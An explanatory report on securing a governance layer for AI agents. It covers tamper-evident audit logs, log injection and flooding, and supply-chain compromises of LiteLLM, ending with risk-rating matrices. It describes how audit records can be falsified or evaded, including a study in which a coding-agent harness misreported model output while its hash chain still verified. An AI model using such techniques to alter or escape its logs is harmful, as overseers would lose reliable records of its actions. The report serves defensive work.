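A *message authentication code* (MAC) is like a hash that also requires a secret key. If the layer adds one to every record, an intruder who can write to the store but doesn't have the key can't produce valid codes for altered records. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that verification caught all 500 attempts to tamper with such a log, 100 for each of five methods, including deleting a middle entry and forging a code. The test didn't include an attacker who cuts off the newest entries or one who has the key, and this protection fails in both cases.

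The component that writes the log needs the key, so an intruder who takes over that component gets the key too. The layer can limit the damage by replacing the key with its hash after each record and erasing the old key. The intruder then can't forge codes for records written before the takeover. The investigator keeps the first key elsewhere and derives the later keys from it.

Signing the records, as the shop does with its policy file, lets investigators check them without a secret key. This matters when several people verify the log, because anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. Signatures don't help against an intruder who controls the signing component.

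An outside copy of the latest hash and the number of records does help. Suppose the shop's accountant received the message "3 records, 423" on Monday. A rewritten chain that ends in 213 would not match the message, and neither would a chain with only two records. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes this for robots controlled by a language model, notes that the time between copies determines how much recent history an attacker can erase unnoticed. If the shop pays two refunds a minute and sends a copy every ten minutes, an attacker could erase the records of up to 20 refunds. The attacker could also stop the copies, so the recipient should raise an alarm when one is late.

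| Attack | Plain chain | Chain with MACs | Chain with signatures | Chain with outside copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing one old record | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Rewriting the chain without any key | Missed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed up to the last copy |
| Rewriting it with the writer's current key | Missed | Missed, unless the key changes after each record | Missed | Revealed up to the last copy |
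| Rewriting it with the key used for checking | Not applicable | Missed | Revealed | Revealed up to the last copy |
| Cutting off the newest records | Missed | Missed | Missed | Revealed up to the last copy |
| Never logging the action | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The copy has to be out of the operator's reach. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that append-only logs still require trust in the operator if they run in the same environment as everything else. The paper publishes its hashes on a blockchain but lists timestamping services and public transparency logs as alternatives. Microsoft rejected blockchains as too complex and too slow in *ADR-0017*, a design record for AGT. Slowness is a good reason not to record every decision on a blockchain, but it hardly matters for a hash sent every ten minutes. The shop could just use an account at another company, with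 different administrators.

AEGIS also requires ATM-1's audit store to have replicas in at least three places. These protect against a fire, but if the replicas automatically copy deletions, an intruder who deletes a record once removes it from all of them.

### Tallam's tests

Tallam measured how often a chain reveals a deletion. In each of 2,000 trials, a program deleted one record at a random position. The bare chain revealed 88.2% of the deletions, missing only deletions of the last record. Adding a periodic signed statement of the latest hash raised the rate to 100%.

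The 88.2% therefore depends mostly on the length of the logs. A random deletion removes the last of *n* records with probability 1/*n*, so a miss rate of 11.8% suggests logs of eight or nine records. With 10,000 records, the same chain would detect 99.99% of random deletions but be no safer, because an intruder hiding recent refunds won't choose records at random.

The trials didn't cover edited or invented records, or an attacker who recomputes the chain. Tallam lists a stolen signing key and a suppressed statement of the latest hash as remaining risks, but didn't test them either. The software simulated the agent and the components that enforce decisions.

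Another test dealt with missing records. Suppose the shop has the records for `read_order` and `send_email` from one conversation but has lost whatever came between them. The investigator can't assume that nothing happened in the gap. Tallam wants a reconstruction to give a range of possible actions that always includes the real ones, and this held in all 1,000 synthetic workflows. But a range as broad as "anything the agent had permission to do" would also pass. Tallam proposes measuring how narrow the range is but gives no results.

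The same test has a second result that is hard to use as evidence. By Tallam's definition, the range should narrow or stay the same as more records become available, yet the paper reports as a success that the range never narrowed. Both can be true only if the range always stayed the same.

### Actions that nobody logged

Cryptography cannot protect records that were never written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. ATM-1 lists completeness as a security property, but the measures AEGIS gives for completeness, such as MACs, the hash chain and restricted write access, protect only records that already exist.

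In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the audit record kept by aider, a program that runs a coding agent. They added a hash chain to the record, then made aider misreport what the model had said. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A separate log of aider's traffic with the model, kept outside aider's control, exposed the false record every time.

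Such gaps also occur without an attacker. SWE-agent, another program for running coding agents, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs because it rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the replies nor the rejections. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

Comparing audit records with a separate outside log revealed tampering far better than careful reading did. Among readers, one AI model flagged 49% of the records that the researchers had altered and 5% of untouched ones, while a human panel flagged 37% and 10%. In a test with all the rules fixed in advance, comparison with the outside log revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks were short coding jobs of at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever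 runs the outside log is honest.

The payment provider keeps its own list of the shop's refunds, outside the audit store. If the audit store lists 412 refunds for a day and the provider lists 415, at least three refunds either bypassed the layer or their records were lost. The shop should compare the lists in both directions, because a refund that appears only in the audit store may have failed, or someone may have invented it. For `send_email`, the mail server's log can serve the same purpose. `read_order` is harder to check because reading changes nothing, so the only other evidence may be the order database's log.

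Zhao shows what such comparisons can establish. For example, a shop might claim that a supervisor approved every refund over $100 in March. A single $240 payment without an approval disproves the claim if the approval log is complete. To support the claim, the shop has to match every payment over $100 to an approval. If it has lost an hour of the approval log, it can't tell whether the payments from that hour broke the rule and shouldn't report them as violations. Zhao also proves, under stated assumptions, that an operator's signatures on its own records can't show that the records are complete, because leaving out an action doesn't change the signatures on the others.

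### Can an agent deny its request?

AEGIS claims that under ATM-1 an agent can't deny having submitted a request. Whether this is true depends on how the agent authenticates. ATM-1 accepts bearer tokens, which anyone who steals them can use. It also protects messages with a MAC whose key the sender and the layer share, so either of them could have produced it.

Suppose the audit store contains a request for a $90 refund with a valid MAC. The MAC proves only that someone with the key wrote the request, and both the support agent and the layer have the key. The layer can reasonably attribute the request to the agent, because it didn't create the request itself. A bank or a court can't, because the layer could have forged the request afterwards.

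AEGIS also mentions a signature on each action. If the agent signs with a private key that only it holds, and the layer keeps the signed request, the layer's claim is much stronger. Cullis comes close to this, since its agents sign a proof for every request and its audit rows include the fingerprint of the signing key. But a fingerprint isn't secret, so a dishonest gateway could put it on an invented row. Even the original proof wouldn't settle a dispute over $90, because it doesn't cover the amount.

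### False entries and floods

An intruder may prefer to add false records rather than delete real ones. In an example from AEGIS, someone inserts an entry showing a query by an analyst called Bob, so that investigators turn to him. MACs stop outsiders from adding records, but they don't stop components that are allowed to write to the log. Cullis limits the damage from outside gateways by marking every row they send as external, so they can't write rows in the name of the shop's own agents.

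A customer can sometimes create a false entry without access to the log. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns of systems that log users' text without encoding it. If the shop's log is plain text with one event per line, a customer could type a line break in the complaint, followed by "supervisor approved refund 1042". The layer would hash and sign the fake line along with the real one. Storing each event as structured data, with line breaks encoded, keeps the customer's text inside its own field.

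Attackers can also make an event too large for the logging system to store properly, according to FINOS. This is especially dangerous if the layer carries out actions even when logging fails, because a thief could then pad a refund request until it leaves no record. Cullis rejects events from outside gateways if the event details exceed 16 KiB, but it doesn't mention the same limit for its own agents' calls. A safer layer would shorten the oversized field and store a hash of the full text, or refuse the refund.

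Attackers can also send so many events that the real ones get lost. AGT queues events for outside monitoring systems, and Microsoft accepts that some may be dropped under extreme load because the main audit log remains the authoritative record. According to Microsoft's *ADR-0020*, AGT also bypasses an outside system for 60 seconds after five failed deliveries in a row. Both choices keep the agents running. But an intruder who can rewrite the main log has a reason to cause such gaps, because the outside copy would expose the changes. If every event has a sequence number, the outside system can at least detect missing ones.

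### Secrets and personal data

A detailed log is also worth stealing because it can contain secrets. ATM-1 gives the example of an attacker who collects 500 tokens from error logs, and LiteLLM's logs have exposed real tokens. Agent Assembly removes secrets and forbidden fields before it writes a record, which is safer than hiding them only when investigators view the log.

Storing hashes instead of text reduces the risk but also makes the evidence less useful. Cullis keeps only a hash of each prompt sent to a model. An investigator can check whether a given prompt matches the hash, but can't recover the prompt from it. Cullis says investigators would have to rely on the agent's own logs for the text, and a compromised agent may have altered or deleted them.

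A customer may also ask the shop to delete their data, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody may change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorizes agents' calls from a separate machine and handles this well. The system encrypts the personal details and includes only a hash of them in its chain. After the retention period, it erases the encrypted details and records the erasure as a new event. The chain still verifies, and the log still shows that the system made a decision.

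The remaining hash can reveal short or predictable data. There are only 10,000 possible amounts from one cent to $100, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. The shop should add a long random value to the details before hashing them, and erase that value along with the details.

### Should the layer act if it can't log?

Cullis writes the audit record after authorizing and sending the call. If the write fails, the gateway logs an error but doesn't stop the call. An attacker who can break the connection to the audit store could therefore make refunds that leave no audit record. As of May 2026, there were plans for an optional mode that denies calls when logging fails.

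Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing passwords and keys, takes the opposite approach. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault doesn't answer requests if none of its enabled logging destinations can record them. When there are several, one successful write is usually enough, but requests hang if a write to any of them never finishes. OpenBao, a fork of Vault, has the same rule.

This strictness can cause outages. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* gives the example of a 390-megabyte log disk that fills up and stops Vault from serving anyone. Operators can't add another logging destination at that point, because Vault can't process the request. If the shop follows this approach, an attacker can stop every refund by filling the log disk. Limits on how much each agent can write, and an alarm when the disk is 80% full, make this less likely.

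For `issue_refund`, the shop should still log first, because a delay does less harm than unlogged payments that continue until someone checks the provider's list.

Calls to `read_order` move no money, but they still need logging, because an unlogged read of 10,000 customers' orders may leave no evidence at all, whereas an unlogged refund will eventually appear in the provider's list. A reasonable compromise is to let reads continue during an outage only while the proxy can save their records to its own disk, and to stop them when that disk is full.

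## How can the build and release pipeline undermine the layer?

Every protection described so far depends on the layer running the code its developers wrote. An attacker who changes that code before it reaches the shop doesn't have to defeat the protections one by one. Suppose a new release of the policy engine contains an extra line that allows any refund to one card. The engine still holds everyone else's $240 refunds, and the shop's start-up tests with $60 and $101 still pass. When the thief requests a $5,000 refund, the layer signs the decision and adds it to an intact hash chain, because the software that signs and logs decisions is part of what the attacker replaced. The payment provider's list also matches the audit store. An investigator would have to run the request through a clean copy of the engine to discover that the decision was wrong.

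ATM-1 includes the CI/CD pipeline among its attack surfaces, but in its table of defences AEGIS lists no preventive control for build tampering, only detection and rollback. The table has no row for a poisoned dependency. When the layer starts, a script compares the hash of the installed program with a hash stored in a file on the same machine. This catches an intruder who alters the program after installation but doesn't update the stored hash. If the attacker altered the program before its release, the pipeline may well have calculated the expected hash from the malicious version, in which case the hashes will match.

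### From source code to a running layer

A change to the layer's code goes through several steps before it affects a refund, and an attacker can interfere at each one.

| Step | What normally happens | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Developers write and review a change. | Add a line that exempts one card from the limit. |
| Dependencies | The build downloads outside packages that the code needs. | Publish a hostile version of one, which then runs with the engine's rights. |
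| Build tools | Compilers, tests and scanners process the code. | Insert code into the finished package, or copy secrets from the build machine. |
| Publishing credentials | A token shows the package registry that an upload comes from the project. | Upload a package built somewhere else. |
| Package registry | A download site stores the finished packages. | Offer a hostile package under a similar name. |
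| Deployment | The shop installs the package with its policies and settings. | Install an old version, or load a different policy file. |

Code review covers only the first row. Attackers published malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway twice in 2026, and both times the project's public source code was clean.

### The March attack through Trivy

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for flaws. The security company Trend Micro points out that a scanner has legitimate access to secrets, which makes it a good place to steal them from. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's pipeline and stole an access token. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and started replacing its credentials, but it didn't replace them all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

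On 19 March, attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious Trivy release. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that they also changed 76 of the 77 version tags on a ready-made build step that runs Trivy. A tag is a label that points to a particular state of the source code, so projects that requested one of the changed tags got the attackers' code instead.

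LiteLLM scanned its own software with Trivy. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, LiteLLM's script always installed the newest Trivy release without checking its hash. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) attributes the attack on LiteLLM to a token exposed through Trivy. But in LiteLLM's own notice, Dholakia and Jaffer described Trivy only as the believed origin while the investigation continued.

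On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Both uploads bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline. The same day, Hopper noted in *LiteLLM Got Owned, and Your Dependencies Might Be Next* (2026) that LiteLLM's source code repository on GitHub had no matching release.

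The malware collected environment variables (settings that often contain keys), SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted the data and sent it to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's. Datadog found that it also installed a background service to fetch and run further code. With a usable Kubernetes token, it could start privileged programs across the cluster.

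In version 1.82.7, the malware was in a file that LiteLLM's gateway loads. Version 1.82.8 also ran it whenever any Python program started on the machine. If the shop's layer had used either version, the attackers could have taken the payment key and sent refund requests directly to the provider.

A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. According to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*, version 1.82.8 kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, which reported the package to PyPI. Someone then closed the public report on GitHub as "not planned" from a maintainer's account, which the attackers had probably taken over. The security company StepSecurity counted more than 196 comments on the report, most of them bot spam such as "Worked like a charm". An operator who looked there for advice could easily have concluded that the problem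 was over.

### How long were the March releases available?

Accounts of how long the compromised packages were available range from 40 minutes to three hours. Dholakia and Jaffer give about 40 minutes, which would mean PyPI blocked the packages at around 11:20. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) gives at least two hours, and Integrity360 puts the block at 13:38. The longer estimates fit the other reported times better. Integrity360 places FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, and FutureSearch says it was the first to report the attack to PyPI, so a block at 11:20 would have come before the first report.

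According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), the packages were deleted by 16:00. Operators don't need to know the exact time, because LiteLLM's notice covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00, and LiteLLM tells them all to check whether they got a malicious version.

The number of organisations the attack exposed is also unclear. Sonatype reports three million LiteLLM downloads on a normal day, or about 2,000 a minute. That rate would give roughly 80,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 370,000 in three hours, but many of those would have been older versions. One company's build system may also download the same package hundreds of times a day.

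### The October attack through LiteLLM's own pipeline

After March, LiteLLM built a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks. It also began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the gateway. On 21 October, an attacker used the new pipeline to publish a malicious release, version 1.107.0.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key ended up in a public repository. The key gave access to an experimental platform on which LiteLLM ran coding agents. LiteLLM soon removed the file and noted that the key had to be revoked, but never revoked it. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation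 and gave full control of every repository.

The attacker used the owner's token to run build jobs that copied out more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. They then tried to make the release process fetch its package from a malicious repository. That change required an approval they couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to turn the restriction off.

Normally, one engineer starts a release, and an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang acknowledges that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

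ATM-1 requires two people to approve policy changes, which is a good defence against one dishonest employee but not against an outsider with two employees' tokens. The shop could require each approver to touch a physical security key, but it would then also have to protect the accounts that can switch this requirement off. Nobody should use those accounts for everyday work or give their tokens to agents.

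The malicious release was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, and the Docker images were available for about an hour longer. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. LiteLLM had removed the release by then, but the removal didn't protect anyone who had already run it.

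### Would the usual controls have worked?

| Control used by LiteLLM or its customers | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Yes, for anyone who didn't upgrade that day | Yes, on the same condition |
| Hash of a trusted copy | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Required signature | Yes, if LiteLLM had signed its packages with a key the attackers couldn't reach | No |
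| Build provenance | Yes, if customers refused packages without it | Only if customers also checked the source it named |
| List of components | No | No |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Probably, against direct uploads | No |
| Seven-day delay before upgrading | Yes | Yes |

*Pinning* a dependency means specifying its exact version, so that new releases aren't installed automatically. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected by the March attack because it pinned its dependencies. In October the attacker published malicious Docker images too, so an operator who had switched to Docker after March and always took the newest image was exposed.

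LiteLLM should also have pinned its build tools. A fixed Trivy version would have kept the malicious release out of its pipeline. Projects that used Trivy's ready-made build step needed to pin it to a commit hash rather than a version tag, because the attackers could move the tags.

A hash helps only if it comes from a copy the operator already trusts. The hash PyPI published for 1.82.7 would have matched a malicious file. StepSecurity found that the March package's own list of contents included the malicious file with a valid SHA-256 hash.

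A signature shows who released a package, but not that the package is harmless. In March, a required signature would have exposed the fake releases only if the attackers couldn't use the signing key. They had probably taken over a maintainer's account as well as stealing a publishing token, so they might have been able to use the key too. According to LiteLLM, its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version in October. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with *keyless signing*, which uses a temporary certificate for each release. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who controls the pipeline can still get valid signatures.

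*Build provenance* is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. The March releases would have had none, because they never went through the pipeline. In October, an accurate statement might have named the attacker's repository as the source. A customer who checked only that the signature was valid would have missed this.

Customers can also compare the package with the public source code. Singh (2026) did this in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* and found three added files that were not in any public version of the source. There were also harmless differences. The release's tag pointed to code labelled 1.108.0, and four of the five edited files had a change that also appears in LiteLLM's legitimate releases, so an alarm for every difference would go off for legitimate releases too. An alarm only for new files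 that run whenever Python starts would have caught 1.82.8 and 1.107.0, but not 1.82.7.

A *software bill of materials* lists the packages and versions a program contains. On the morning of 24 March, an entry for LiteLLM 1.82.7 would have looked like a routine upgrade. Once someone has discovered the attack, the list becomes useful because it shows which machines have the bad version. It helps most at companies that never chose LiteLLM but got it as part of an agent framework. The pipeline needs its own list, because a list for the finished product would omit Trivy, which LiteLLM used only during the build.

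With short-lived credentials, the pipeline gets a temporary publishing token for each release, and no developer has a permanent one. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* describes this arrangement at Mozilla.ai and concludes that a compromised developer account can't publish a malicious package there. The arrangement would probably have stopped the direct uploads in March, provided the scanner ran separately from the job that requests the token. But Mozilla.ai's conclusion holds only if the developer's account can't change the pipeline or approve a release. In October, the attacker used stolen accounts to do both, and the March attackers might have been able to do the same with the maintainer's account.

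### Waiting a week

Waiting seven days before installing a new release would have prevented both attacks, since both releases disappeared within hours. The shop needs no special tools to do this, but the delay only helps if other people install the release sooner and notice a problem. That might take much longer if the malware doesn't crash anyone's machine. For example, a single line that exempts one card from the refund limit could go unnoticed for months.

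Delaying updates also leaves known flaws open. LiteLLM released the fix for its SQL injection flaw on 19 April, so a shop that waited seven days would have installed it on 26 April, the day of the first known attack. A shop that stayed on version 1.82.6 to avoid the March malware was vulnerable to the same flaw. A shop should therefore have a faster route for security fixes, in which a developer compares the new package with the old one before installing it.

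Restricting the layer's outgoing connections would limit the damage from a bad release. The layer needs to reach the payment provider, the mail server and a few other addresses, but not a newly registered domain that resembles LiteLLM's. ATM-1 includes a rule against unexpected outgoing connections, although AEGIS classifies it as detection. The shop should enforce the rule on a separate firewall, because malware on the layer's machine might be able to turn off a local one. A separate firewall would have kept the March malware from sending the data it stole to that domain, but it wouldn't stop a release that approves the wrong refunds.

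### Look-alike packages

The malicious LiteLLM releases came from the real project's accounts. An attacker without such access can publish a package under a similar name and wait for someone to mistype the real one. If the shop's engine uses a package called `refund-rules`, the attacker might register `refund-rule`. A signature check that accepts any valid signature won't catch this, because the attacker can validly sign their own package.

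An attacker can also publish a malicious package under exactly the same name as a legitimate one. Suppose `refund-rules` exists only in the shop's private registry. Some installation tools search public and private registries together and choose the highest version number, so if an attacker published version 99 of a public `refund-rules`, the shop's build could download that instead.

People can also make this mistake when no attacker is involved. Someone who wants software for the AEGIS architecture behind ATM-1 may install the unrelated acacian/aegis. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends a private mirror that offers only approved packages. This works well for a governance layer, which should need few packages and rarely need new ones. The build machine should have no other package source, or it may fall back to the public registry when the mirror lacks a package.

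### Policies that go through the pipeline

Many companies treat policies like code. An author edits the $100 limit in a repository, a colleague approves the edit, and the pipeline tests, signs and deploys the file. This gives every change a history and a reviewer. But whoever controls the pipeline can also sign and deploy a $10,000 limit, and the engine will load the file because its signature is valid.

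The expected hash in ATM-1's drift check adds no protection against an attacker who controls the build and release pipeline if that pipeline also writes the hash. Policy tests that run in the pipeline add none either, because the attacker can skip them or report that they passed.

It would be safer for the approver to sign the policy on a separate computer, with a key the pipeline never receives. The pipeline could still refuse to deliver the file or deliver an older one, but it couldn't change the limit. The approver has to sign the exact file the engine will load. If the pipeline later combines the signed file with settings for the test or production system, a $10,000 limit meant for testing could end up in production without anyone approving it there.

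Releasing policies and code separately also limits what one stolen account can do, since a policy author's account doesn't need permission to replace the engine. But the two still have to work together. Suppose a new engine version expects a field called `refund_limit`, while the signed policy still calls it `max_refund`. If the engine treats a missing limit as no limit, a legitimate upgrade removes the rule even though both signatures are valid. Before each release, the shop should test the new engine with the policy in production.

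### After a bad release

ATM-1 responds to build tampering by rolling back to the last known good version. This removes the malicious code from the layer's own program but leaves the stolen keys valid. In the March attack, it could also have left behind the background service the malware installed outside the package. Datadog advises rebuilding critical systems from clean images, replacing every credential the affected program could reach, and checking anything recently published from the same environment.

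Revoking compromised credentials sooner could have ended both attacks on LiteLLM early. Aqua Security left some of Trivy's credentials working after the February theft, and LiteLLM left its exposed master key working for more than four months. An old key keeps working after a new one is issued unless someone revokes it. After replacing its payment key, the shop should use the old key to try a one-cent refund on a test order and confirm that the provider refuses it.

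## How should the surfaces be ranked by access and risk?

No company can fix every weakness in its governance layer at once, so it has to decide which surfaces to protect first. For ATM-1, AEGIS rates nine surfaces by the access an attacker needs and the risk each surface carries:

| Surface | Risk | Access | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy management plane | CRITICAL | Internal | Configuration |
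| Capability registry | CRITICAL | Internal | Configuration |
| Engine logic | CRITICAL | Internal | Runtime |
| Identity and credential store | CRITICAL | Internal | Identity |
| CI/CD pipeline | CRITICAL | Internal | Deployment |
| Request ingress | HIGH | Network | Protocol |
| Tool proxy | HIGH | Both | Execution |
| Audit store | HIGH | Internal | Data |
| Links between organisations (federation) | MEDIUM | Both | Network |

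All five CRITICAL surfaces are internal, so an attacker presumably has to get inside the organisation's network first. They are harder to reach than the request ingress, but they control more. A thief with the support agent's token can propose refunds one at a time through the shop's ingress, and the engine still checks each against the $100 limit. An intruder in the policy management plane can raise the limit for every later refund, and one in the CI/CD pipeline can replace the program that reads the limit. The audit store is the only internal surface rated lower, probably because changing the record of a refund doesn't move any money.

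AEGIS doesn't explain how it weighed difficulty of access against control for each surface, but it does publish a general method for rating risks.

### The likelihood and impact matrix

To find the level of a risk, AEGIS uses this matrix:

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | LOW | LOW | LOW | LOW | MEDIUM |
| Low | LOW | LOW | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH |
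| Medium | LOW | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH | CRITICAL |
| High | LOW | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH | CRITICAL |
| Very high | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH | CRITICAL | CRITICAL |

A catastrophic event is a HIGH risk at low likelihood and becomes CRITICAL only at medium likelihood. A major event is HIGH at medium and high likelihood and becomes CRITICAL at very high likelihood.

If AEGIS used this matrix for the nine surfaces, its CRITICAL ratings imply that attacks on internal surfaces are fairly likely, because a low-likelihood attack can't score above HIGH, however much damage it does. Alternatively, the ratings may mostly reflect impact, in which case they don't indicate how soon an attack might come.

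AEGIS also leaves the words in the matrix undefined, so two people can read "low likelihood" very differently. The shop could define them like this:

| Likelihood | Chance in a year | Impact | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Under 1% | Negligible | Under $100 |
| Low | 1–5% | Minor | $100–$1,000 |
| Medium | 5–20% | Moderate | $1,000–$10,000 |
| High | 20–50% | Major | $10,000–$100,000 |
| Very high | Over 50% | Catastrophic | Over $100,000 |

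Wide bands can put risks in the wrong order. A 40% chance of losing $900 is high likelihood and minor impact, which makes it LOW. A 6% chance of losing $2,000 is medium likelihood and moderate impact, which makes it MEDIUM. But the expected loss is $360 a year for the first and $120 for the second. The matrix is good enough for sorting fifty risks into groups, but when the shop has to choose which of two risks to spend money on, it should compare their expected losses.

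In ATM-1's overview, AEGIS (2026) lists four factors for ranking threats: likelihood, operational impact, how easily the company can detect the attack, and how hard it is to prevent. The matrix has room for only two. Detection can be part of the impact estimate, because the loss depends on how long an attack continues. If an intruder raises the refund limit and takes $5,000 an hour, the shop's loss is moderate if it notices after one hour but reaches $120,000 if it notices after 24. Difficulty of prevention affects what the shop can do about a risk and when, but it doesn't make the risk smaller.

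### Ranking the shop's surfaces

Suppose the shop makes these estimates while its policy management plane is reachable only from the office network:

| Surface | Event | Likelihood | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request ingress | A thief with the agent's token issues small refunds | High | Moderate | MEDIUM |
| Policy management plane | An intruder raises the limit to $10,000 | Low | Catastrophic | HIGH |
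| Capability registry | A changed address sends the payment key to a stranger | Low | Catastrophic | HIGH |
| Tool proxy | An intruder copies the payment key | Low | Catastrophic | HIGH |
| Audit store | An intruder deletes a night's refund records | Low | Major | MEDIUM |
| CI/CD pipeline | A poisoned release steals the payment key | Medium | Catastrophic | CRITICAL |

The pipeline ranks first by expected loss. If the shop estimates a 10% chance per year of a poisoned release and a loss of $200,000, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. For an intruder in the management plane, a 3% chance per year and the same loss give an expected loss of $6,000 a year.

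Now the shop moves the administrators' login page onto the public internet so that policy authors can work from home. An intruder can do no more damage than before, but anyone can try leaked passwords. If the chance of a break-in rises from 3% to 30%, the rating goes from HIGH to CRITICAL and the expected loss from $6,000 to $60,000, three times that of the pipeline. The registry moves up too if administrators edit it through the same page. Requiring a physical security key at login might cut the chance to 4% and return the rating to HIGH.

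ATM-1's table wouldn't reflect any of this, because it already rates the management plane CRITICAL when it is internal. Access depends on how a company installs the layer, so a vendor's published rating can't replace a check of what is reachable. The shop should also keep the likelihood and impact estimates next to each rating, since "CRITICAL" alone can mean either a 6% or a 60% chance of disaster.

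### Do ATM-1's ratings agree with each other?

AEGIS also rates individual attack vectors. Critical vectors need immediate action, high ones need action within a month, and medium ones need only standard controls. A surface should be rated at least as high as the worst attack on it, but two of ATM-1's surfaces are rated lower. Federation is a MEDIUM surface, but poisoning federation signals is a high vector. The audit store is a HIGH surface, although tampering with audit records is a critical vector.

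A surface can reasonably have a higher rating than any single attack on it. In their study of agent skills, Pandey and colleagues placed 749 skills in the critical band for overall exposure, although only two individual risk findings were critical. Their exposure score combines everything a skill can reach, so many smaller powers can add up to a critical total. The same reasoning could justify the registry's CRITICAL rating, even though the worst vector that clearly concerns it, an agent granting itself new capabilities, is rated only high. Combining powers in this way doesn't justify rating a surface below its worst vector.

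The severity list also rates only 16 of ATM-1's 21 vectors. It omits authorization bypass, in which an attacker reaches a tool without going through the policy engine. AEGIS's overview lists this threat as "governance bypass", one of two top risks it rates critical. Adding it to the severity list would probably raise the tool proxy from HIGH to CRITICAL, because AEGIS's example of the threat is a direct call to a system that only the proxy should reach. Identity spoofing is critical in the severity list but only high in the overview.

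AEGIS rates replay attacks low "with good nonce", which assumes that the defence already works. It rates policy tampering critical, even though ATM-1 has signatures and two-person approval against it. The list therefore compares replay after controls with policy tampering before controls. A team that works through the list from the top may never reach replay, and so never build the nonce check that the low rating assumes.

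Rating every threat twice, once without its controls and once with them, would be clearer. For the shop, replay might be MEDIUM without a nonce check (medium likelihood, moderate impact) and LOW with one. Policy tampering might be CRITICAL without signatures and HIGH with them. The first rating shows which controls are essential to the shop, and the second shows how much risk remains. If a control stops working, as Cullis's replay check does briefly after a restart, the first rating applies again.

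### What CVSS measures

Security teams rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. The flaw that made LiteLLM accept invented tokens has a score of 8.8 in the CVE Program's record. An attacker can exploit it over the network without a login, special conditions or help from a user. The record rates the loss of confidentiality as high, integrity as low and availability as none.

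CVSS 4.0, the current version, also includes a rating for how much harm the flaw does to other systems behind the vulnerable one. The record lists this harm as "none" in all three categories, which is strange for a gateway, whose main job is to reach other systems. Whoever scores a flaw can't know which tools each customer has connected, so the shop has to rate this harm again for itself.

CVSS also can't rate a weakness that isn't a software flaw. A rule that lets a thief collect fifty refunds of $99 has no score, because the engine is working as designed. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a system that uses a language model to assess agent skills, reports a similar gap. Its data-exposure and supply-chain cases got CVSS scores of only 1.84 and 2.30, but the system still rated them suspicious because the danger was in instructions that an agent would follow. This result is only suggestive, since the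 same model supplied the inputs for both CVSS and the alternative score.

### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) proposes a quicker assessment without numbers. The assessment covers an agent's *reachable surface* (the data, systems and actions it can get to), its *effective blast radius* (the harm still possible when the controls work) and its *maximum completed effect* (the worst thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision).

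The support agent can reach every order, the refund tool and the email tool. If the shop caps the agent's automatic refunds at $5,000 a day, that is the maximum completed effect in money, because anything more needs another decision. The blast radius also includes every order the agent can read. OpenAI points out that approval before a message goes out doesn't undo the reading of sensitive data or prevent disclosure by another permitted route.

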